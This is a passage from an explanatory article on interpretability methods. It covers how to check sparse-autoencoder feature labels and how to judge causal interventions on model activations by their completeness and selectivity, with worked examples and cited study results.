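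However, the score couldn't distinguish four similar versions of an SAE. Chanin trained each version three times, and the scores varied much more between training runs and between checkpoints than between versions. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, but he couldn't use them to check the score's accuracy because they have no text to label.

Two other measures, which remove selected SAE features and check the effect on probes, failed more obviously. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A stable average for label scoring therefore doesn't establish that the scores are right, let alone that a particular feature has the right label.

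### Intervening on the activations

All these tests change the text or the label and observe the feature. Showing that the model uses the feature requires intervening on the activations. The intervention should be *complete*, meaning that it thoroughly changes the model's representation of the target concept, and *selective*, meaning that it changes the representation of other properties as little as possible.

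Suppose we alter a model's activations for "The bridge opened in 1932" to make the speaker seem unsure. The intervention is complete if a separately trained certainty probe now gives the activations the same score as those of a hedged sentence. It is selective if probes for tense, topic and politeness give the same scores as before.

*Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of intervention and finds a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. It defines reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45.

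No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. Methods that changed a concept to another value were much more reliable than those that erased it, so making a confident sentence look doubtful is probably a better test than deleting the certainty direction. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on the models' behaviour.

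Overlapping directions can cause this trade-off. If the directions for certainty and politeness have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation by 1 along the first also moves it by 0.5 along the second. A smaller move would disturb politeness less but leave more of the original certainty.

In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three candidate reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B and tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. The researchers describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first two interventions probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Without a measure of selectivity, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the features contribute to reasoning or because any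 disturbance of this size would lower it.

### When the two tests disagree

For the certainty probe, the search and the intervention could give four combinations of results:

| | Moving the activations changes how sure the model's replies sound | The replies don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Few valid counterexamples | The probe tracks certainty, and the model probably uses that information | The model may not use the information, or the intervention was incomplete |
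| Many valid counterexamples | The model may use a cue, such as the word "probably", or the intervention also changed something else | The label is probably wrong, and there is no sign that the model uses the direction |

Agreement in the top-left cell is strong evidence only if the intervention was selective. If the intervention also changed politeness, for instance, that might be why the replies changed.

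The bottom-left cell is easy to misread. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and the text that follows may then look more reflective. The intervention appears to confirm that the feature represents reflection, although the feature only detects a word that usually comes before reflective text.

The table also assumes that the concept a feature detects is the one it promotes in the output, which is often false. Liu and colleagues found good descriptions of both for 215 features in Gemma-2-2B. In only 29.3% of cases did the two descriptions have the same meaning. In 63.7% they differed but had a sensible connection, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection. One of these responds to the word "progress" and promotes British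 forms such as "whilst". (A language model helped to sort the features into these groups, and the researchers reviewed the results.)

A feature could detect doubt perfectly but, when amplified, make the model recommend checking a source instead of sounding unsure. This result would be evidence against the claim that the feature makes the model sound doubtful, but not against the claim that it detects doubt. It helps to label what activates a feature separately from what it promotes, and to test each label against its own evidence.
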